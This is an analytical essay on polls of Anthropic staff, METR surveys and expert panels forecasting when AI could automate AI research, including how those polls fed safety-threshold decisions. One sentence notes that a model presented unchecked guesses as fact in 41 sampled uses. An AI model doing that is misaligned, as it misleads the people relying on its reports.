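The researchers' answers are more relevant, but the missing 20% may be the most important part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but has large gaps in its judgment when choosing goals. It identifies these gaps as what separates current AI from a system that could design its own successor.

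A researcher might spend 32 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, running experiments and writing up results, and the other eight deciding what to try next and what the results mean. AI that could do the 32 hours of work would meet the 80% standard even if it could not choose a research question.

Respondents may also have understood "current work" differently, because much of it in August 2026 was already supervising AI. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half their work week. Staff have responded by building tools to track what agents are doing, which the researchers call "meta-work".

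Two employees could both answer "80% by 2030" and mean different things. If one counts this supervision as part of the job, AI would have to check much of its own output to do 80% of the job. If the other thinks only of the tasks they used to do by hand, the bar is lower, and AI may already have been close to it when the poll took place.

The 75% average is a share of hours within jobs, so it does not show how many employees AI could replace. It would be the same whether AI could do three-quarters of every employee's work and replace nobody, or fully replace three employees in four and do none of the fourth's work.

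The question about a Nobel-level discovery is closer to research, but it doesn't measure whether staff expect AI to replace AI researchers. A specialized system that predicts how molecules behave might produce such a discovery and be useless for training language models. An AI system could also replace an ordinary AI researcher without doing Nobel-level work, since most human researchers never do any. People who expect one of these milestones by 2030 will often expect the other too, but the 91% figure can't be applied to both.

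### Shares at one date

The survey asked all the staff about 2030, but asked half of the US adults about 2027 instead. The percentage who expect something by a single date puts a limit on the group's median year but doesn't identify it. If 91% of respondents expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the median respondent expects this in 2030 or earlier. The median respondent also expects AI to be able to do 80% of their work by then, since over half said yes to that question.

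How much earlier is unknown. If 60% of respondents had 2027 in mind, the median would be 2027. If most of them thought AI would barely meet the deadline, the median would be 2030. The deadline is also a little vague, because some people take "by 2030" to mean before the year begins and others before it ends. For someone answering in August 2026, the deadline is about three years and four months away on the first reading and about four years and four months away on the second.

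The 91% is also a share of people, which is easily confused with a probability. Suppose employees said yes whenever they put the chance above 50%. If everyone who said yes put it at 51% and everyone else put it at zero, the average would be about 46%. If everyone who said yes was certain and everyone else put it at 50%, the average would be about 96%.

### What the missing employees could change

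Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes. If it had that many in August, about 25% took part in the poll and 3,966 did not. The results for the whole company depend on how those people would have answered.

For the Nobel-level discovery, 91% of 1,334 respondents is 1,214 people. The lowest possible share among all staff comes from assuming that every missing employee would have said no:

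1,214 ÷ 5,300 = 23%

The highest comes from assuming that they would all have said yes:

(1,214 + 3,966) ÷ 5,300 = 98%

The gap between the two limits equals the share of staff who didn't answer, here 75 percentage points. By comparison, if the respondents had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the 91% figure would be only about 1.5 points.

Neither limit is realistic, since it would be very strange if thousands of Anthropic employees all gave the opposite answer to their colleagues. A more useful assumption is that the employees missing from the survey think like the general public. That is still pessimistic, because they also chose to work at an AI company and use its models. The table shows all three cases, with "over half" counted as exactly 50%.

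| Result | Respondents | All staff, lowest possible | All staff, if the missing answer like US adults | All staff, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 23% | 52% | 98% |
| At least 80% of current work by 2030 | 50% | 13% | 16% | 87% |
| Average share of work hours by 2030 | 75% | 19% | 40% | 94% |

The result for the Nobel-level discovery is quite robust. Even if the employees missing from the survey were no more optimistic than the average American, a slim majority of all staff would expect AI to have this ability by 2030. The majority would disappear only if fewer than about 36% of the missing employees expected this.

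The claim that over half of staff expect AI to be able to do 80% of their work is much more fragile, because a small difference between respondents and other employees could make it false. If 55% of respondents said so, but only 45% of the employees who didn't respond would have, the share for the whole company would be about 48%.

The headcount in August was probably below 5,300, because the company was growing quickly. With 4,500 employees, the limits for the Nobel-level discovery would narrow to 27% and 97%. Skipped questions would widen them. Park reports that Sacher and colleagues could use the answers of only 1,093 staff in their economic model, which suggests that some of the 1,334 respondents skipped questions. If only 1,093 people had answered the question about the Nobel-level discovery, the lower limit would be 19% with a headcount of 5,300.

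The calculation would change more if Anthropic had invited only some of its employees. If it had invited 2,000 at random and 1,334 had replied, the response rate would be 67%, and the limits would narrow to 61% and 94%, plus a small allowance for the random selection. The 25% is the share of the company that took part, which equals the response rate only if everyone was invited.

It also matters why people didn't answer. The poll was open for just three working days in mid-August, so some employees must have been on vacation. Their absence shouldn't bias the results, since there's no obvious reason for them to have different views about AI. Others may have been too busy, and the busiest people might be those working on the newest models. Some skeptics may have found the questions silly. Missing these last two groups could skew the results in opposite directions.

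### Staff opinions and company forecasts

Sacher and colleagues say repeatedly that the answers are employees' own opinions and don't represent Anthropic's plans or official forecasts. The distinction matters because nobody at the company had to reconcile the 1,334 answers with each other, its hiring plans or its computing budget. An official forecast would usually go through that process, and could end up earlier or later than the staff median.

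The company also had a financial reason to keep its employees' guesses separate from its own projections, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 2 November, 17 days after the survey came out. A company selling shares also benefits if investors believe that its products will soon be able to do most office work. None of this shows that the staff answers were insincere, but Anthropic ran the poll and decided what to publish from it.

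Sacher and colleagues say they surveyed Anthropic staff because these employees build and use frontier AI every day, so their answers show how the people closest to the technology see the future. That reasoning is fair for a single company, but the survey did not include staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it does not show whether they would agree.

### Earlier surveys and calls to publish more

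In August 2025, when Anthropic had about 3,000 employees, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 detailed interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. The engineers reported that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly the tedious ones.

This 20% is not directly comparable with the 75% that staff expect by 2030. The 20% is how much work engineers could hand over completely at the time, while the 75% is about what AI will be capable of in any department. An engineer who fully delegates 20% of their work may already use AI for nearly all of it.

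In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which appears to be the questionnaire from 2025, engineers estimated how much of their work had involved AI 12 months before, choosing from bands 20 percentage points wide. Memories of that kind are unreliable, and a regular poll would make them unnecessary. It would also let outsiders compare what staff predicted with what they later reported. The 2026 poll had ten times as many respondents as the 2025 survey and covered every department, but the questions and respondents were so different that comparing the two can't show whether anyone's timeline has changed.

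Will Depue, formerly of OpenAI, has called on the labs to publish their internal polls. There is a good case for this, because a poll is easy for a lab to run and only its staff can describe their own expectations. Outsiders currently rely on a few interviews, remarks by executives, and smaller staff polls about particular models.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog proposed that outside researchers write the survey they would like lab leaders to give their engineers and researchers. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. Using the same questions would let people compare results across labs, which they couldn't do if each lab published answers to its own questions. One lab might ask about 80% of current work and another about replacing a junior researcher. The same reader recalled hearing Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, say that one of his priorities for the year was better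 data on how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

If publishing polls is voluntary, a lab can run several and release the one it likes best. The published polls could then be misleading as a group even if each one is sound. Labs could avoid this by announcing the questions and dates in advance and committing to publish the results, whatever they are.

Anthropic could also release more data from its existing poll. Sacher and colleagues calculated a separate growth figure for each of 1,093 employees, so the company must have had the individual answers. A chart of how many employees chose each share of work hours would show whether their answers were similar or fell into distinct groups. If Anthropic recorded departments, it could also publish the researchers' answers separately.

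## What staff say about current models and the next year

Six months before Anthropic polled its staff about 2030, it asked 16 of them whether its newest model could already do a junior researcher's job, or could after three more months of work on the tools around it. Staff can answer this from their own experience with the model. Anthropic used the answers to help decide whether the model had crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

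### The poll on Claude Opus 4.6

The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had previously used automated tests to show that its models fell short of it. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of those tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic described the poll in the system card for Opus 4.6, the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Staff judged whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if engineers improved its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model take actions, keep notes and work through long tasks.

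Earlier polls focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job.

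Anthropic reasonably asked people about contradictory answers, but it contacted only those who had said yes. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too. For instance, one of them might have pictured an experienced researcher, and might have switched to yes if asked about it. Following up only on the yes answers could only lower their number.

The share saying yes fell from 31% to zero after a few conversations, so the answers weren't very stable. The sample was also tiny. Even if 16 randomly chosen people had all said no from the start, up to 21% of all technical staff could plausibly have said yes.

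Several respondents who answered "no" still thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, and said it sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day with some guidance. They thought its tools and limited awareness of context held it back. Others said it lacked "taste" or struggled to revise a plan when new information came in. Someone who sees tools as the main obstacle might expect automated researchers much sooner than someone who sees taste as the main obstacle, but both would have answered "unlikely".

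### METR's criticisms

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this argument rested primarily on the poll of these 16 people, because the model had passed most of the automated tests.

METR had seen the questions, and its most important criticism is about the answer options. The most skeptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would have picked the same answer. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

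The wording may also have encouraged skeptical answers. Staff read at the start of the questionnaire that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these minor issues. It also thought staff might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, but it found no reason to suspect strong pressure in the summaries it received of the five follow-ups.

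One of those five people never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had turned a missing response into a negative one. METR proposed saying instead that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It dropped the criticism from a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

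One missing answer hardly changes the percentages, but Anthropic had claimed that the respondents were unanimous, and it didn't have the evidence for that.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review and deserves credit for allowing it.

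### Later polls on the Mythos models

Anthropic repeated the question in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model, and reported the results in that model's system card. The two polls compare as follows, assuming that the person who thought Mythos Preview already qualified isn't among the four in the next row.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
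| Already a drop-in replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Could become one within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 11 | 13 |
| Anthropic questioned those who said yes | Yes | No |

The first answers were almost the same for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with five people in each poll choosing one of the two optimistic options. This is surprising if people judged both models by the same standard, because Mythos Preview was much better. Perhaps respondents had become stricter after learning from Opus 4.6 how much of the job remains once a model can code well. But the polls were so small that chance could easily have hidden a real change in opinion.

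The wording also changed slightly in April, when Anthropic described the job as that of a research scientist or engineer and reported a "50% chance" instead of a probability above 50%. Anthropic suspected that the optimistic numbers would fall again if it talked to the respondents, but it didn't do so. Because the original answers were left intact, the Mythos Preview result is easier to interpret than the claim that nobody thought Opus 4.6 qualified.

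The answers also mattered less by then, because Anthropic had changed its policy. Under the new policy, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Even if all 18 respondents had thought Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher, that wouldn't have met the first condition.

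Anthropic later published more of the Mythos survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, noted an "extreme gap" between what respondents thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months. Respondents were almost evenly divided on week-long tasks with unclear instructions, and leaned towards expecting success on well-defined tasks of the same length. Most didn't expect the model to fully replace a junior researcher. These answers together are more useful than the answer about replacement alone, because they show which parts of the job respondents expect AI to master first.

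Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that Claude Mythos 5, the next model to advance its capabilities, hadn't crossed the threshold. It said the model wasn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI hadn't caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. To support the first reason, Anthropic described mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses, including 41 cases in which the model presented an unchecked guess as fact. The second reason relied partly on unpublished internal measures, which may include staff polls.

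Staff opinion probably still influences these decisions. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the official responsible for the policy based their judgment partly on conversations with employees. Outsiders can't tell how many of those employees agreed.

### The fourfold productivity claim

The Opus 4.6 poll also asked staff how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an average of around 4 times, compared with having no AI. This was a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers. For example, the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4, while their ordinary mean is 5.

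The fourfold figure seems to come from a much larger poll. Anthropic's system card gives no sample size for it, but METR refers to a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic had tried to avoid relying on heavy users for the Opus 4.6 poll, but enthusiasts may be more likely to answer a poll on Slack, so some of the increase could come from differences in who replied.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, argues that the 4x figure is probably much too high if it means what most readers would assume. On that reading, Anthropic would get as much done with its current AI as it would without AI if its employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt's rough estimate is 1.55x, and he believes that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question would give a number closer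 to 1.5 than 4.

"Fourfold productivity" could instead mean that staff would need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, though they might never have chosen to do much of that work by hand. It could also mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which Greenblatt considers much less useful than having the same employees work four times as fast.

Even a true fourfold gain wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if staff become U times as fast and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of U^0.55. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and a third from training larger models, which faster staff don't accelerate. The overall pace is therefore:

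⅔ × U^0.55 + ⅓

The following table applies this formula to several estimates of U.

| Gain in staff speed | U | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate | 1.55 | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's estimate, explained below | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 1.8 times |
| Needed to double the pace, on this formula | 5.3 | 2 times |
| Needed to double the pace, according to Anthropic | about 40 | 5.4 times |

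The last two rows show a large disagreement. Anthropic thinks progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times the one staff reported, while Greenblatt thinks a gain a little above five would be enough. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for gains below about 30 times, but that limit can't explain such a big difference. Anthropic may not take its own poll literally, and may expect staff to be reporting figures like 40 by the time progress really doubles. If so, it would be clearer for Anthropic to say that.

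METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated the gain from the amount of code written rather than from opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, although others at METR disagree.

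This estimate depends on new code being as useful as old code. Kwa mentions evidence from early 2025 that AI might make code about 1.8 times as long for the same purpose. That would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2.1. Researchers may also write more code than they need because AI has made coding fun.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company uses AI in its own research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. This figure is closer to the share of work done by AI than to the opinions Anthropic collected. If researchers spend much of their day instructing agents and checking results, they could get three days of output from the agents without becoming three times as productive.

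### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to avoid some of these problems in its own survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. The largest groups were 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR doesn't say how many respondents work at frontier labs, so the results can't be treated as lab opinion. METR would like to repeat the survey inside major AI companies.

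METR's median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR also used one of the value questions to ask the same people about the past and the future. Their median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

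Respondents therefore expected AI to become more useful, but at a slower rate. The estimated gain rose by 54% in the first year, and they forecast a 25% rise in the second. At the first year's growth rate, the figure for March 2027 would be about 3.1 instead of the forecast 2.5. People may have misremembered March 2025, or forecast cautiously because 2.5 felt safe. But the forecast isn't evidence that a typical respondent expected AI research automation to take off within the year.

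METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so people with strong opinions about AI could be heavily overrepresented.

METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They could also have given that finding too much weight, or AI may help less in their jobs. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

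The highest answers also look doubtful. METR examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two and was confident that both were exaggerating. It was somewhat suspicious of two more and had too little information to judge another two. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that the quantity of this person's work had increased more than its value.

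### Why a speed-up can feel larger than it is

The finding that METR's staff had in mind came from an early 2025 trial in which METR randomly chose which programming tasks developers could use AI for. As Kwa summarizes it, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Their inexperience with AI was part of the reason, and models have improved enormously since then, so today's lab staff probably don't make errors of the same size. Newer measurements are hard to get because AI is now so useful that developers are reluctant to work without it, which has prevented METR from running a similar trial.

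Even people who judge every task correctly can get a misleading total, because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The other nine-tenths of the week goes as before:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The academic can truthfully report doing the week's work almost four times as fast. But without AI, they would have spent that tenth of the week on research and never built the site. If the site is worth no more than the research it replaced, AI has added no value. Anthropic staff could similarly report a fourfold gain when the real gain is modest, particularly if they use agents to build many things they would otherwise have skipped.

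First impressions of a new model may also be too favorable, because people notice the tasks it has just made easier before they notice what still slows them down. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had designed.

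METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value a company's employees produce, because these respondents are less likely to mistake their own speed for value. Greenblatt would prefer to ask employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't typical. Both proposals should give better estimates of productivity, but neither would show how views are distributed among lab staff.

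### From the next few months to a timeline

The question was only about Opus 4.6, so a person could think that model would never replace a junior researcher and still expect automated researchers very soon. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6, before the three months in the question had passed. Someone who answered no for Opus 4.6 might have expected Mythos Preview to succeed.

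Staff could also expect AI progress to accelerate sharply without any model replacing a whole employee. METR describes a situation in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results, while people decide what to study. Staff who expect this could all answer no when polled about drop-in replacements, even though it would transform their field.

Productivity estimates are easier to connect to a timeline, but the connection still depends on other beliefs. Greenblatt's median forecast for an AI system that automates coding would fall from 4 years away to about 1.3 if Greenblatt became convinced that Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive. The forecast for AI that matches people at AI research and development would fall from 5 years to 2.5. Greenblatt says this is almost entirely because such a large gain would mean that today's models are closer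 to those milestones than they seem, and that faster progress from here would matter less.

Staff named taste as a weakness in the polls on both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A researcher who thinks taste will take another decade to automate could accept the fourfold productivity figure and hardly change their forecast.

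## Expert panels, anonymous polls and forecasting platforms

Anthropic's polls asked staff about its current models or about what AI will be able to do by 2030, so they don't produce a median year. Outside organizations ask for years and probabilities, and some respondents work at frontier labs. But the published results usually cover broad groups such as "industry", which mix a few lab staff with many other people.

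### Lab staff on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most promising of these sources because it records where its members work. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and surveys the panel about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

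Twenty of the 76 industry panelists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker and xAI isn't on the list, so the number of frontier lab staff could be a little below or above 20. Either way, they make up roughly 6% of all the experts.

People in industry were the hardest to recruit. The table sorts participants by the list on which the organizers first found them. It shows fewer than 76 from industry because some industry panelists came from other lists or through referrals.

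| Field | People on the recruitment list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Murphy and colleagues also tracked employees of "top AI labs", a wider group of companies that train the largest models. These employees made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to respond as everyone else.

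To correct for this, the organizers gave the lab employees who did respond more weight, which raised their share to 16%. They made similar adjustments for age, experience and other characteristics, and the main results didn't change. The unchanged results are only weak evidence that lab staff agree with the rest of the panel. If lab staff gave an event a 60% chance on average and everyone else gave it 20%, doubling the weight of lab staff would move the overall average only from 23% to 26%.

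Weighting also can't replace forecasts that people withhold. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. This is the honest thing to do, since there are prizes for accuracy, but it removes some of the best-informed answers where they would be most useful.

The panel's organizers report results for industry as a whole. They compared the four fields on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the fields expect similar futures and that this casts doubt on the common belief that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast progress.

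The second conclusion is too strong if "AI company" means a frontier lab, because lab staff are a minority even of the industry group. If all 20 people at the five companies said 2028, and the other 56 industry panelists gave dates spread evenly between 2030 and 2060, with a median of 2045, the industry median would be about 2040. If the rest of the panel had the same spread as those 56, the median for all 339 experts would be about 2044. The 17-year gap between lab staff and everyone else would therefore lower the industry median by only about five years and the full panel's median by about one.

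Many of the questions also covered topics that lab staff have no special knowledge of, such as robotaxi trips and drug sales. Someone who expects automated AI researchers in 2028 could still agree with an economist about how fast regulators will approve new drugs.

The Forecasting Research Institute could publish a separate median for the 20 people. The estimate would be imprecise, since even with a random sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the fifteenth-lowest. But it would probably show a gap as large as 17 years, unless the 20 disagreed widely, which would also be useful to know.

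Murphy and colleagues compare the panel's forecasts with lab leaders' public predictions and find that the median expert expects much slower progress. The comparison covers only a few executives, so it doesn't show what their employees expect.

### When the panel expects AGI

The panel's most direct timeline question, in its eighth survey (20 April to 11 May 2026), was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor.

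Panelists predicted the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

Both years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone with exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same person would give a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it comes this century, which is 60% overall. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in about 2057. Most people who see "2050" quoted as the experts' timeline won't realize that it leaves out the possibility of no AGI this century.

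This milestone is also much harder to reach than automated AI research. A system could run AI research by itself and still be worse than the best lawyers or therapists. A lab researcher who expects automated AI research in 2029 could agree with the panel about 2050 if they thought the remaining occupations would take another two decades. Many people who expect early automation would reject such a long gap because they think automated research would quickly solve the other problems too.

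The same survey asked about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, this time with an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds at eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

When the survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly as long as respondents forecast for December.

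The panel had also underestimated progress in its survey on AI research and development in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The test had only 15 problems, so the model reached that score by solving five.

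If the panel tends to predict benchmark results later than they happen, it may also predict AGI too late. A lab employee who gives an earlier date than the panel isn't necessarily biased. But AI companies can train directly for the skills that benchmarks measure, and good scores don't guarantee that AI can do every office job.

The highlights of the research and development survey cover indirect signs, such as hiring, but don't include a date for automated AI researchers. The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to remain around 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies until 2040. Some panelists attributed this low figure to AI and others to the wider economy, so two people with very different AI timelines could give the same answer.

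### Uncertainty and disagreement on the panel

LEAP is especially useful for studying the spread of views because it separates each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Murphy and colleagues measured both for every question that let panelists give a range in the first three surveys. Individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts for 51%.

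In one representative forecast, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The middle half of the experts gave central estimates between 9% and 30%, while a typical expert's own middle range was 9% to 28%. Disagreement among the experts was therefore about as large as their individual uncertainty.

The published range for AGI is 2039 to 2065. The median expert sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the range describes individual uncertainty. It doesn't show that half of the experts gave dates within those years, and their central estimates could be more tightly grouped or more spread out.

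The same calculation for lab staff would show whether they are more like group A in the opening example, who share one uncertain forecast, or group B, who split into two confident camps.

In the first survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" progress in 2030 as the best description of events. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The much-quoted 23% needs care because the original report incorrectly presented it as the probability of "rapid" progress by 2030.

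The share of panelists expected to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. One person might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another might be sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of panelists will call progress rapid. Both would answer 23%, but the second gives almost no chance to the dramatic scenario. The institute changed the wording after readers pointed out the problem, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

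The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show whether they change their minds. In both the first and the eighth survey, panelists compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These changes are small given how much AI improved in those nine months, and they can't be due to new people joining.

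### Other outsiders

People outside the labs also disagree about timelines. Most of the 111 US participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems within a few years. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AGI. Some of the gap between these groups and LEAP comes from wording, because their definitions differ. Still, a lab median of 2031 would look ordinary next to one of these groups and extreme next to LEAP.

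Superforecasters' proven record is a reason to use them as a comparison. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that they earned it on near-term current events, and that the skill might not carry over to something as distant and new as AGI.

Before LEAP, the usual comparison was with people who publish at AI conferences. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year difference shows how much the wording of a question can matter.

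Conference authors include academics and industry researchers, but surveying them misses lab staff who don't publish. Nonresponse can also skew the results. Murphy and colleagues note that people who answered an earlier survey in the same series had less experience and fewer citations than those who didn't, and that these traits were associated with more optimistic views about timing.

### A pilot study and a closed workshop

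LEAP covers little of what happens once AI can do research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this in the 2025 pilot mentioned earlier, with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. METR reports that one expert had a doctorate in computer science, one had a relevant master's degree, and three others had done machine-learning research. It does not give the experts' employers, so any number of the eight could have worked at a lab.

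The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods used. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

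The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may have already expected AI to become this good, or doubted that it would be enough.

The experts reacted much more strongly to a scenario in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought the acceleration more likely than not. They apparently saw a big difference between AI that does excellent month-long projects and AI that can take over a researcher's job. METR warns that the sample is small and doesn't represent AI experts in general.

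In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed-door workshop, lasting a day and a half, for frontier lab staff and people from government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

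This sounds like group B. But the description applies only to participants with strong views, and people with strong views usually disagree widely. Many others at the workshop may have been unsure. Toner and colleagues describe the camps by what they expect rather than by where their members work, so lab staff could have been in either camp or both.

The workshop is more informative about why such disagreements last. Each camp can explain away evidence that seems to favor the other. People who expect slow progress might point out that AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, and people who expect fast progress can reply that the models just need better software tools. If AI automates more research tasks, the first camp can say those were the easy ones.

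Some participants also expected that as AI took over research tasks, researchers would keep finding new work that AI couldn't yet do. If so, AI research could speed up enormously and still need people. A lab researcher who believes this could give a very early date for AI doing most of today's tasks and a very late one for AI running the full research cycle.

### The Cerebral Valley, METR and Conjecture polls

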